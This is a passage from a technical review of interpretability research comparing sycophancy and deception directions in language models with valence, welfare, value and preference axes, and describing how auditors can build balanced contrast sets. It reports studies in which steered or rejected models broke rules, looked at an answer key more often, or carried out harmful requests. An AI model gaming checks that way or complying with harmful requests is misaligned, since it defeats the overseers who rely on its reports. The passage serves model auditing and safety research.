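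The results of the two removal tests are compatible. Suppose two entries in the residual stream both record sentiment, but the model's later layers use only the first. Deleting the first entry would ruin the model's classifications, but a newly trained probe could still detect sentiment from the second. So a model can depend heavily on one valence direction even if that direction doesn't contain all of its information about valence.

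Removing a valence axis from a trait direction therefore may not remove all the valence. If the rest of a sycophancy direction still predicts flattery, the prediction might rely on valence encoded in other directions.

Radwan and colleagues used the nine-story recipe to build axes for 20 concepts, including politeness, urgency and sarcasm, and the axes overlap considerably. On average, an axis separated the opposite ends of its own concept with an AUC of 0.97 and those of the other concepts with an AUC of 0.83. They interpret the gap as evidence that the axes are specific, but 0.83 is high for concepts they describe as unrelated, even though choosing the more favorable orientation for every pair inflates it somewhat. Either valence or the style of stories written to a common plan could cause this overlap.

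The recipe did badly on toxicity, with an AUC of 0.59 on real online comments. The researchers suggest that a single direction may be too simple for toxicity, or that the toxic stories the model wrote were too mild. The second possibility is a reason to test any axis built from generated text on human-written text.

### Valence among emotion vectors

Nine emotions are a small sample, and with different stories the first component might not have been valence. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used 171 emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the model's activations over each set, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions from each average. They also removed the main ways activations vary across emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated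 features.

The first component of the resulting vectors ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, it correlated 0.81 with valence, or how pleasant people consider an emotion. The second component correlated 0.66 with arousal, or how intense an emotion is. The first component explained more of the variance than any other, but still only 26 percent. Emotions therefore vary along many other dimensions, even though they differ in pleasantness more obviously than most things do.

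Scores on the emotion vectors also depend on the token at which they are measured. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point, so scores on a user's message largely reflect the user's mood. Scores at the last token before the model's reply correlated 0.87 with scores during the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. An auditor who measures valence on the user's message could therefore mistake the user's unhappiness for hostility in the model's reply.

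van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both models on both sets. The table shows the layer at which the first component correlated most strongly with human ratings of valence.

| Model | Author of the stories | Best layer | Correlation with human valence |
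|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B (32 layers) | Apertus | 23 | 0.72 |
| Apertus-8B (32 layers) | Gemma | 31 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) | Apertus | 13 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) | Gemma | 16 | 0.83 |

The best correlations are close to the 0.81 in Claude, but they occur at very different layers. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero for most of the first half of the network. In Gemma, it fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 and never recovered. The overall arrangement of the emotion vectors changed little across that drop, so Gemma probably still represented valence after layer 16, but no longer as the largest component.

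The valence direction also differed between layers. When Apertus read its own stories, the absolute cosine between the valence directions of any two layers was at most 0.49. The nine-story axis in Qwen3-4B changed similarly, with a cosine of 0.29 between the input and final layers. An axis from one layer is therefore a poor reference for a trait direction from another. Van der Ben and colleagues did not steer or ablate, so their results don't show whether either model uses these directions.

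### Good and bad news at different depths

A single axis would also require the model to treat good and bad as opposites. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, questions this using three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. He wrote 100 sets of three prompts, in which a person has just been accepted into a dream PhD program, been rejected from it, or received an email about it. He then used activation patching, copying the activations from the good-news or bad-news prompt into the model's run on the neutral prompt, one layer at a time, and measured how the probabilities of various next words changed.

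Good news had its largest effect 53 to 66 percent of the way through the network, and bad news 14 to 27 percent of the way through. Venkatesh concludes that positive and negative valence are separate processes, not two ends of one axis.

The evidence for separate processes is fairly weak. Most of the words that counted as negative responses were neutral, such as "okay", "noted" and "fine", so the measure partly contrasts enthusiasm with flatness. The peak layer is also hard to interpret for bad news, because the paper defines it as the layer with the maximum change in a positivity score, and bad news should lower that score. Venkatesh himself offers a simpler explanation for the early peak, that words like "rejected" and "failed" are easy to recognize without much context.

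His steering results partly support a single axis. Adding the good-news direction made 92 to 100 percent of neutral prompts more positive, and subtracting it made 70 to 84 percent of them more negative, but steering with the bad-news direction gave inconsistent results. An auditor should still check that neutral text scores between good and bad text, because an axis that detects only bad news could separate good from bad while giving good and neutral text similar scores.

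### Choosing a reference axis and checking it

No axis described so far is ready to use as a general measure of good and bad. The Valence-Assent Axis may partly measure agreement, and the story-based axes measure pleasantness, but flattery is often pleasant too. Axes built from a model's rewards, progress or preferences are also candidates. An auditor could choose and check a reference axis from any source in five steps.

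1. Build separate axes for pleasantness and moral approval, because sycophancy may lean opposite ways on the two. Build an agreement axis as well, from neutral factual questions with a balanced number of yes and no answers, and report its cosine with both.

2. Keep the traits out of the material. The nine stories would need some editing for a study of toxicity, since the anger story features a driver who cuts someone off and laughs. Use at least two sets of texts by different authors, and build each axis once from each set.

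3. Record the activations at the layer and kind of token used for the trait directions. If the axis works poorly there, move the trait directions as well. Choose the layer using human ratings of valence, before looking at any overlap with the traits.

4. Fix the axis and test it on new material written by people, preferably of a different kind. An axis built from stories should also work on reviews, headlines and individual words. Include neutral items and questions asked both ways round. Include cases where pleasantness and morality conflict as well, such as a cheerful account of a successful fraud and an honest but painful diagnosis. The pleasantness axis should favor the fraud, and the moral axis the diagnosis.

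5. Ablate the axis while the model judges new items, and compare the damage with that from other directions along which the activations vary as much. Then train a new probe on what remains, and report how well it still predicts valence.

Noise in the reference axis, like noise in the trait directions, limits the overlap an auditor can find. Suppose two estimates of the valence axis, each made from a different set of texts, have a cosine of 0.5 and differ only through independent errors. Even a "sycophancy direction" that matched the true valence axis exactly would then have a cosine of only about 0.71 (√0.5) with either estimate. The auditor should work out this limit before deciding that a trait direction is mostly separate from valence.

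## Finding an evaluative axis in the model's rewards, progress and preferences

Sentiment axes built from stories and reviews mostly measure whether a text describes something good or bad. A model may also represent whether its own task is going well, and whether it would choose that task over another. One of these can be positive while another is negative, as in the following invented cases.

| The model's task | What the text describes | How the task is going | Would the model choose it? |
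|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately summarizing a report on a massacre | Something terrible | Well | Probably |
| Failing again and again at a puzzle about a birthday party | Something pleasant | Badly | Yes |
| Writing a cheerful email that will trick people out of their savings | Something pleasant | Well | No |

A trait direction could correlate with any of these columns. The deceptive answers in a contrast set may describe worse things than the honest ones. The model may also have been less sure that it was answering well when it wrote them, or they may be answers it would normally refuse to write. An auditor who compared the deception direction only with a sentiment axis would miss the last two possibilities.

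Williams (2026) makes similar distinctions in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of whether language models have states that work like pleasure and displeasure. He points out that a cool-headed chess player can keep track of who is winning without feeling much about it. He also distinguishes being in a bad state from believing that someone else is in one, and from playing a character who is in one.

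### Reward and punishment in a neutral maze

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) looked for an axis that tracks how well things are going for the model. They trained models to move through a text maze using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. The maze's tiles were emoji chosen to have no good or bad associations. One emoji gave a reward, another gave a penalty, and a third gave a tiny penalty per step. The researchers call the first two Gold and Mold, but the models never saw those words.

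After training, the researchers averaged a model's activations over the paths that ended on Gold and subtracted the average over all other paths. They did the same for Mold. The resulting reward and punishment vectors were nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.947 in Qwen3-4B.

Some of that opposition comes from the subtraction. If the remaining two groups count equally, each vector contains its own group's average minus half of the opposing group's. The cosine would then be −0.5 even if the three averages were unrelated and equally far from a common center. Li and colleagues, who repeated the training, found a cosine of −0.573 at the same layer before training, so training accounts for the change from −0.573 to about −0.95. The figure also comes from layer 35, where the vectors are most opposed, while their average cosine over all layers is only −0.21. But the vectors remained opposed when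 Han and colleagues subtracted only the neutral tile's average, which would give a cosine of about +0.5 if the averages were unrelated.

Steering with the punishment vector changed the models' behavior on tasks unrelated to mazes. They described their own state more negatively, refused more requests, and became less likely to answer "True" when asked whether their own answer was correct. On math problems, they repeatedly announced a mistake and started again. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

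These vectors also had the same effects on models that had not been trained on the maze. After training, the reward and punishment vectors fell on opposite sides of an emotion-valence axis, but vectors extracted from the untrained models did not. Han and colleagues conclude that training attached the maze's outcomes to an axis that already existed. They call it a functional welfare axis because it seems to track whether the model is succeeding or failing at what it is trying to do, but they do not claim that the model experiences anything.

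This axis has little in common with the pleasantness of emotions. Williams reports a cosine of 0.12 between it and the main valence component of a set of emotion vectors. That is more than two random directions would have, but only 1.4 percent of one axis's squared length lies along the other.

The welfare axis could still partly encode agreement, which is also the rival explanation for Lu and colleagues' Valence-Assent Axis. Answering "True" and complying with a request both express agreement. In the math test of whether the axis tracks success, Han and colleagues told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong" and measured the activation immediately afterward, so the reading might reflect those words rather than success.

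It is also unclear how much such states matter without steering. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, survey ten results and conclude that naturally occurring states are weaker than steered ones. Steering along a proposed "pain" direction led models to choose harmful options in 25 to 75 percent of trials, while ordinary text that raised the score on that direction never did. In their own experiment, however, simply rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers made it more likely to break rules and increased the rate at which it looked at an answer key by 38 percentage points.

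### Whether the model is on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a related direction without training the model. "Value" here is the reinforcement learning term for, roughly, the expected success of the current course, not moral value.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The player receives +1 or −1 after each attempt and eventually discovers the rule. The researchers then took the next paragraph the player wrote and averaged Qwen3-8B's activations over the tokens after the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule. They subtracted the average over the tokens before that point. For example, in "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", they compared the words after the dash with those before it.

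At layers 21 and 22, the resulting axis separated the two parts of such paragraphs with an AUC above 0.95 for 25 new rules. This test is weaker than it sounds because the second part always comes later, so a direction that tracked only position in the paragraph would also do well.

Results on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve competition math problems, then asked it whether its answer was correct. The projection score was higher when they filled in "yes" as its reply than when they filled in "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the pattern reversed, so the axis does not simply encode agreement. Steering toward high value made the model less likely to correct itself with phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually", and steering toward low value made it more likely.

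In programming problems, correct code scored higher on the axis than corrupted code. But replacing variable names with single letters lowered the scores by 0.69 standard deviations, more than adding bugs did. The renamed programs still work, so the axis must partly measure how orderly the code looks.

A prompt can also have low value without having bad content. Among prompts from a public chatbot site, the lowest-scoring included questions about the status of Taiwan, but also a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The highest-scoring were requests to extract specific information from a passage in a fixed format.

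Jiang and colleagues also separated the model's confidence in its own course from the desirability of an option. They made a second axis, the "boundary" axis, by contrasting the paragraph written just after the player's first positive feedback with the one just before it. They then trained copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "accordion", from lists, and measured how often each axis ranked that word highest.

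For ten of these copies, the preferred word scored highest on the value axis in 36 percent of the model's answers, up from 24 percent before training. When the word was only an option in the user's list, the figure barely changed, from 19 to 20 percent. Scores on the boundary axis rose in both places. Steering an option in the user's list along the boundary axis made the original model choose it more often (44 percent of the time, up from 38), but steering along the value axis did not. So a direction for "this option is good" and a direction for "I am doing well" can behave differently in the same model.

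### What the model would choose

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied preferences by having Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included math problems, ordinary chatbot requests and requests for help with harmful acts. From the choices, the researchers calculated a utility for each task, which is higher for tasks the model tends to pick.

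They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of the task prompt. For an activation *x*, the prediction is *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*, where *w* is the preference vector. The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87, so the probe learned more than which topics have high utilities.

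In Gemma, the researchers added the vector at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. This moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. The same method had almost no effect in a small trial with Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there.

The researchers trained the probe on the model's default Assistant persona, then applied it while Gemma played other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross. Kross's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the probe's predictions correlated positively with Kross's preferences (0.24). That correlation is weak, but it would have been negative if the probe had only reproduced the Assistant's preferences. Steering worked for every persona the researchers tried.

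The clearest result came from 500 harmful requests, each paired with a benign request on the same topic. The researchers supplied an answer that carried out each request and measured its score on the preference vector. On average, harmful answers scored 4.52 lower than benign ones under the Assistant persona but 1.15 higher under the Kross persona.

A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which processes the same words but does not play the persona, still scored the harmful answers lower under Kross. The gap reversed completely only in Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. In Qwen, and at the end of the request in both models, it shrank without changing sign.

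"Preferred by the current persona" is not the same axis as "morally good", because the harmful answers did not become morally better when the model adopted a cruel persona. Steering the Assistant persona toward "preferred" also made Gemma carry out 65 percent of a set of harmful requests, up from none. Steering toward moral goodness should not have increased that share.

This complicates any comparison with persona vectors. If the evil and harmless prompts used to build an evil vector make the model adopt two different personas, each set of answers contains what its own persona prefers. Preference could then largely cancel out of the vector without reducing the moral difference. Little overlap between the evil and preference directions would therefore not show that the evil vector is free of moral evaluation.

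The preference direction also isn't exactly the same for all personas. When Gilg and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of seven personas, the average cosine between the vectors was only 0.09. By comparison, when they refitted the Assistant's probe leaving out one source of tasks at a time, the cosines with the original were at least 0.70. Yet probes trained on one persona predicted the choices of others moderately well, with an average correlation of about 0.44. Probes with low cosines can still make similar predictions because activations vary more in some directions than in others. The conference abstract calls the representation "largely shared", while the full paper claims only that some preference information transfers.

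Probes transferred less reliably when the persona came from training. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the original model predicted the preferences of eleven fine-tuned characters better than the original model's own preferences did. But between the Assistant and a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic, the probes' correlations were only −0.10 and 0.05. An auditor worried that training has changed a model's character should therefore check whether a preference vector from the original model still predicts the new model's choices.

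Choices and reports also don't always measure the same thing. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) asked models to compare pairs of past conversations and to rate how happy each had made them. Williams reports an average correlation of 0.47 between the two measures across 42 models. Models were more likely to end conversations that they ranked as unhappy, but he notes that both results could come from a learned judgment that a conversation is inappropriate.

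### A fuller test of what a direction measures

Most of these studies show that a direction predicts something and that steering along it changes behavior. Li and colleagues went further by deciding in advance what should and should not change the score. In their maze, an unavoidable wind carries the player to a good or bad tile, which adds or subtracts 15 points. In half of the games, this is announced three moves earlier.

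If a direction measures how good the outcome was, its score should not depend on how the game reports the result. The researchers fitted a direction on games that reported the change as a number (+15 or −15) and tested it on games that reported it in a sentence. In Qwen3-4B, the AUC fell from 0.670 to 0.648, so 87 percent of its margin above chance (0.5) remained. The share was at least as high in the other models.

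The score also should not depend on whether the model knew the outcome beforehand. The researchers fitted a direction on announced games and tested it on unannounced ones, with the same numerical report of the result in both. Much less of the excess remained on the unannounced games.

| Model | Number to sentence | Announced to unannounced | Announced to unannounced, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
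| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Outcomes are often harder to read from the activations in unannounced games, even with a direction fitted on those games. The last column adjusts for this by dividing the announced direction's excess by the excess of a direction fitted on unannounced games, which gives the share of the available signal that the announced direction captures. The share is about half in three of the models. In Gemma it is all of the signal, but the signal there is weak and the figures are unreliable. The failure is therefore less severe than the original measure suggests, but in most of the models the direction still depends on whether the outcome was announced.

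The models had no trouble understanding the result. When asked whether the wind had raised or lowered the score, they were right every time.

To find out what affected scores along the direction, the researchers edited transcripts from a version of the game that reported only the landing position. They replaced the announcement of a good tile with that of a bad one, or the reverse, and left everything else unchanged, including the moves. In Qwen3-4B, this slightly reversed the gap in scores between good and bad outcomes. Swapping the reported landing position instead removed only 18 percent of the gap. The comparison somewhat favors the announcement, because it names the tile outright, while the model has to work out what a position means. Even so, the scores depended heavily on the announcement, although it was a forecast that was already out of date.

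If the direction measures anticipated value, the gap should also grow as an announced event approaches. The researchers found that it grew in both Qwen3 models and GPT-oss-20B but shrank in Gemma.

Steering and removal also gave different results. Steering along the direction changed 3.8 percent of Qwen3-4B's moves, while a bad announcement changed about 41 percent. Even removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements by only 1.8 percent.

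Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on Han and colleagues' maze and repeated the tests. Removing the direction at three layers now reduced the difference by 19 percent, so the model depended more on the direction than it had before training. Steering changed only 1 percent of moves, partly because the trained model moved more predictably. The steering result alone would have suggested that the direction mattered less after training.

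The direction also became a better predictor of future points. Its share of what the researchers' statistical model could predict rose from about 3 percent to 38 percent, though that model explained only 26 percent of the variation in future points. The dependence on announcements weakened, but swapping them still removed 70 percent of the gap. These results come from a single training run. A second run with a smaller batch size and a slower schedule changed the direction much less, and its share reached only 9 percent.

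### How a direction can steer without being one valence state

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose one entry in the residual stream records what the model was told to expect and another records what happened, with 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for no information. A good announced game gives (1, 1) and a bad one gives (−1, −1), so the difference of means points along (1, 1). Good and bad unannounced games give (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference of means points along (0, 1). The two directions have a cosine of 0.71. Li and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.75 in Qwen3-4B, after correcting for noise, in the games that reported only the landing position.

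On the direction computed from announced games, the scores of good and bad outcomes are 2.8 apart in announced games but only 1.4 apart in unannounced ones. Changing a good game's announcement to a bad one gives (−1, 1), which scores zero. A bad game with a good announcement also scores zero, so the gap disappears, much as it did in the edited transcripts. The direction appears to measure whether outcomes are good or bad only because the announcement always matches the outcome in announced games.

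Steering along (1, 1) would change behavior if later layers used either entry. Removing that direction might still do little, because a transformer can attend to the announcement's tokens and recover the forecast from them. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the model has a single valence state, or that it normally uses this direction to respond to good and bad news. The preference vector shows the same gap between the effects of steering and removal, since removing it left 98 to 99 percent of Gemma's choices unchanged.

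Li and colleagues' results count only against the claim that the direction measures how good the outcome was, whether or not it was expected. They don't rule out other kinds of valence. People often feel differently about an expected win and a surprising one, so a state resembling human feeling might well depend on history.

An auditor can test a sycophancy direction in the same way. If every flattering example in the contrast set follows a user's plea for reassurance, the direction may partly measure the plea. The auditor could first decide how much of the signal should remain, then fit the direction on conversations with such pleas and test it on unsolicited flattery.

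The table lists the candidate axes and the alignments researchers have measured. Most of the axes come from different models, which do not share coordinates, so a cosine between vectors from two models is meaningless. To compare the welfare axis, the value axis and the preference vector directly, an auditor would have to rebuild all three in one model.

| Axis | What researchers fitted it on | Measured alignments |
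|---|---|---|
| Functional welfare axis (Han and colleagues) | Rewarded and punished paths through a neutral maze | Cosine of 0.12 with the valence of emotion vectors; −0.947 between its own reward and punishment vectors |
| Value axis (Jiang and colleagues) | Text before and after a player satisfies a hidden rule | Similar effects to the welfare axis on confidence and self-correction, but no cosine |
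| Boundary axis (Jiang and colleagues) | Paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback | Responds to preferred words in the user's prompt, where the value axis does not |
| Preference vector (Gilg and colleagues) | Choices between pairs of tasks | Average cosine of 0.09 among the vectors for seven personas; also separates true from false statements |
| Maze outcome direction (Li and colleagues) | Good and bad outcomes of an unavoidable wind | Cosine of 0.75 between versions from announced and unannounced games, rising to 0.90 after maze training |

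## Building contrast sets that separate a trait from its good or bad standing

Comparing a trait direction with an evaluative axis can show that the direction includes valence. An auditor can also try to keep valence out by choosing the examples differently, as Li and colleagues did when they varied the outcome of a maze game separately from its announcement. Most contrast sets instead compare bad answers that show the trait with good answers that don't, such as a swindler's lies with a helpful assistant's honest replies. The resulting "deception" direction then also includes whatever distinguishes bad answers from good ones.

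### How valence enters the difference of means

Suppose the activation for an answer is

activation = *T* **t** + *V* **v**,

where *T* is +1 if the answer shows the trait and −1 if it doesn't, and *V* is +1 if the answer is good and −1 if it is bad. The vectors **t** and **v** are what the trait and valence contribute. The usual contrast set has bad answers with the trait, which average **t** − **v**, and good answers without it, which average −**t** + **v**. The difference of means is 2**t** − 2**v**. More examples don't help, because trait and valence change together in every one of them.

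A balanced set has equal numbers of all four combinations. Valence then cancels within each group, so the two averages are **t** and −**t**, and their difference is 2**t**. More generally, suppose half the answers in a set show the trait and half are good, and let *r* be the correlation between *T* and *V*. Then *V* averages *r* among answers with the trait and −*r* among the others, so the difference is 2**t** + 2*r***v**. The usual set has *r* = −1 and the balanced set has *r* = 0.

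In this invented example, the trait is deception, **t** is (3, 0) and **v** is (0, 4). The usual set gives the direction (6, −8) and the balanced set gives (6, 0).

| Answer | Activation | Score on the usual direction | Score on the balanced direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious deception | (3, −4) | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Cruel honesty | (−3, −4) | 1.4 | −3.0 |
| Kind deception | (3, 4) | −1.4 | 3.0 |
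| Tactful honesty | (−3, 4) | −5.0 | −3.0 |

The usual direction perfectly separates the two kinds of example used to build it, but it ranks cruel honesty as more deceptive than kind deception. Partial balancing may not fix this. If 80 of every 100 deceptive answers are malicious and 80 of every 100 honest ones are tactful, the correlation *r* between deception and kindness is −0.6, and cruel honesty still scores as slightly more deceptive than kind deception.

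The same algebra predicts the overlap between two trait directions. Suppose a second trait's own part has the same length as **t** and is at right angles to both **t** and **v**, and both sets have the same *r*. The earlier formula for directions with a shared part then gives a cosine of *r*²|**v**|² / (|**t**|² + *r*²|**v**|²). With the lengths above, the cosine is 0.64 when *r* is −1, 0.39 when *r* is −0.6, and 0.07 when *r* is −0.2. An auditor who balances both sets and still finds a cosine of 0.6 can therefore look for a cause other than the valence of the examples.

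The effects of trait and valence on the activation might not be additive. If the model represents kind and malicious lies differently, the activation has a further term, *TV* **w**. This term cancels in the balanced set, but the difference of means is 2**t** + 2**w** among good answers and 2**t** − 2**w** among bad ones. The auditor should compute both differences. If they point in very different directions, their average may fit neither kind of lie well.

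### Peabody's thrifty and stingy people

Calling someone thrifty instead of extravagant describes how that person handles money, but it is also a compliment. In the 1960s, the psychologist Dean Peabody addressed this problem by pairing descriptions so that their content and their evaluation vary separately.

| | Careful with money | Free with money |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Thrifty | Generous |
| Bad | Stingy | Extravagant |

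The columns now differ in spending and the rows in approval. Peabody (1968), in *Group Judgments In The Philippines*, used 14 pairs of scales built to separate what a trait describes from whether people approve of it. Filipinos and Chinese people living in the Philippines judged their own group, each other's group, Americans and Japanese. They tended to disagree about how good each group was but to agree about what it was like. For example, two judges might both see a group as restrained, while one called it thrifty and the other stingy. A single scale from thrifty to extravagant would have hidden much of that agreement.

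### Four cells for deception and for sycophancy

For deception, the four cells are kind lies, malicious lies, tactful honesty and cruel honesty. Lying to hide a surprise party is a kind lie, and telling a nervous speaker that everyone was bored may be cruel honesty. But those examples also differ in topic and tone. A better-controlled design uses the same answer in every cell, such as "She's at her sister's house" when someone asks where Anna is.

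| Who is asking | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's worried mother | Good honesty | Bad deception |
| A violent ex-husband | Bad honesty | Good deception |

Length and wording can't separate these cells because the words are identical. The asker can't either, since each asker appears in one honest and one deceptive cell, and in one cell of each valence. Every prompt should mention both the sister's house and another possible place. Otherwise a true answer would stand out by repeating a place named in the prompt.

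Sycophancy needs cells that vary pleasantness, because flattery is usually warm.

| | Warm | Cold or hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Calling a weak essay brilliant | Telling a user who is wrong that all his critics are idiots |
| Not sycophantic | Calling a brilliant essay brilliant | Telling a user that a weak argument fails |

Balancing sycophancy against moral approval is harder. Flattering a gunman to keep him calm would be sycophantic and good, but such cases are rare, and a model asked to write hundreds of them may produce stilted text. If one of the four cells has a quality that the others lack, half of that quality ends up in the difference of means.

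When one cell has few examples, the auditor should average within each cell first and then average the cell means, so that the larger cells don't dominate. This makes the estimated direction noisier. With 100 examples in three cells and 10 in the fourth, its variance is more than three times what it would be with 100 in every cell, assuming that answers vary equally within each.

### Traits that are bad by definition

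Some traits leave a cell of the contrast set empty because they have no good version. A lie can be kind, but evil cannot be good, and cruelty and toxicity have much the same problem. *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984) explains that Peabody's 1967 study left out the adjectives whose evaluation and content he could not separate. The 1984 study added the missing adjectives about achievement and affiliation. Its factor analysis of 55 scales then mixed evaluation with description, and he had to rotate the factors deliberately to separate them.

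An auditor can still hold badness constant instead of balancing it. Bad answers with the trait average **t** − **v** and equally bad answers without it average −**t** − **v**, so the difference is again 2**t**. For evil, this might mean comparing an answer that harms someone on purpose with one that does equal harm through carelessness. The resulting direction would separate malice from negligence, which is narrower than "evil" but easier to interpret. If people judge malice worse than negligence even when the harm is equal, some valence remains. The auditor could also remove valence statistically after building the direction, but that has its own risks.

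A third possibility is to replace a trait like evil with narrower traits that can each appear in both good and bad examples. Wanting to control other people, for example, can be protective in a parent and tyrannical in a boss. But the narrower traits will probably leave out something people mean by evil, possibly the badness itself.

### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment with separated cells, on agreement. They built conversations in which a user makes a claim about arithmetic or a simple fact, and the model gives its own answer.

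| | The model's answer is correct | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| The model disagrees | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

A model may repeat a user's mistake because it can't produce the correct answer. The researchers therefore kept only items where, without a user's claim in the prompt, the model put at least 2.7 times as much probability on the correct answer as on the next most likely one and gave the correct answer in at least 40 of 50 samples. They also added praise to some answers, independently of whether the user was right.

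Each behavior's direction was the difference of means between examples that showed the behavior and all the others. In Qwen3-30B, the sycophantic-agreement direction separated sycophantic agreement from the other examples with an AUC of only about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, but above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier labeled 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine agreement, but only 24 as disagreement.

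The cosine of about 0.07 that the two agreement directions reach by layer 25 is easy to overinterpret. Suppose **a** is the part of an activation that marks agreement and **e**, at right angles to it, is whatever distinguishes agreeing with true claims from agreeing with false ones. With four equal cells, the genuine direction is proportional to **a** + **e** and the sycophantic one to **a** − **e**. Their cosine is

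(|**a**|² − |**e**|²) / (|**a**|² + |**e**|²).

This cosine is near zero whenever the two parts are about equally long. At a cosine of 0.07, plain agreement would make up 53 percent of the squared length of the sycophantic direction. At 0.99, the cosine in the early layers, it would make up more than 99 percent. So the model clearly separates the two kinds of agreement by layer 25, but the sycophancy direction may still be about half agreement.

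Steering also seemed to separate the behaviors. Averaged over layers in Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement by 17 percentage points and the other behaviors by at most 1 point. Adding the praise direction changed praise by 9 points and the other behaviors by at most 0.4 points.

For the two kinds of agreement, however, this test could hardly have had a different result. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Pushing it toward any kind of agreement could then only raise agreement with false claims, and pushing it away could only lower agreement with true ones. The researchers did both, so a single general agreement direction would have produced much the same result.

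Their test on questions about popular misconceptions is better evidence because the model's initial results left room for change. The test had no knowledge filter, and the rates below are shares of all answers.

| Steering in Qwen3-30B | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Toward sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
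| Toward genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Away from genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |

Each direction mostly changed the behavior it corresponds to, although the effects are small. In longer conversations where users kept pressing a false belief, the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction. The gap was much smaller for the number of times the model reversed its position, which rose by 0.14 with the sycophantic direction and 0.10 with the genuine one.

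### A sycophancy direction that suppresses true agreement

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found that a more ordinary sycophancy direction affects both kinds of agreement. He gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of 25 topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats", and asked each time whether it agreed. Asking about both sides helps avoid mislabeling a stable preference as sycophancy. For example, the model agreed 90 percent of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually rejected the reverse claim, so it was apparently expressing a preference.

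Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement and steered the model with the difference. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89 percent from a baseline of 93 percent. But the model also agreed less often with true statements, such as that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. That agreement fell by 14 percent in one of his comparisons and 20 percent in another, from a baseline of about 96 percent. A test that included only the false versions of these statements would have missed this drop, because the model almost never agreed with them even before steering.

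The two studies differ mostly in what they subtracted. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted one cell with the other three, which keeps **e** in the direction. Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, which gives mainly **a**. Steering against **a** should lower both kinds of agreement. So a model can represent sycophantic and genuine agreement separately even if a direction named "sycophancy" does not distinguish them.

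Buchan's measurements inside the model fit this explanation. The main ways activations varied within sycophantic agreement and within factual agreement were less similar than in random splits of the same data (0.15 against 0.32, where 1 means identical). The steering direction projected almost equally onto both. Steering at an early layer may also contribute to the lack of specificity, since he steered at layer 8 of 32, and in other models the two kinds of agreement are still nearly indistinguishable that early. The early layer can't be the whole explanation, because he saw the same lack of specificity at layer 16.

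It is less clear why sycophantic agreement fell so much further. Buchan argues that a higher starting point can't simply explain the gap, because the baselines were similar. He suggests that the difference arises while the model writes its answer or in parts of the network that his method doesn't resolve. But percentages are a poor way to match baselines this high. A model that answers yes in 20 trials out of 20 might have a 97 percent chance of answering yes or a 99.999 percent chance, and reversing the second would take much stronger steering. The results also depended on the prompt. When he dropped the instruction to talk like a friend, the model agreed with only 5 percent of the claims it had sycophantically agreed with before, and weaker steering cut agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 percent. All of these steering results come from one model, since the method barely worked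 on the other one he tried.

### Praise that the user has earned

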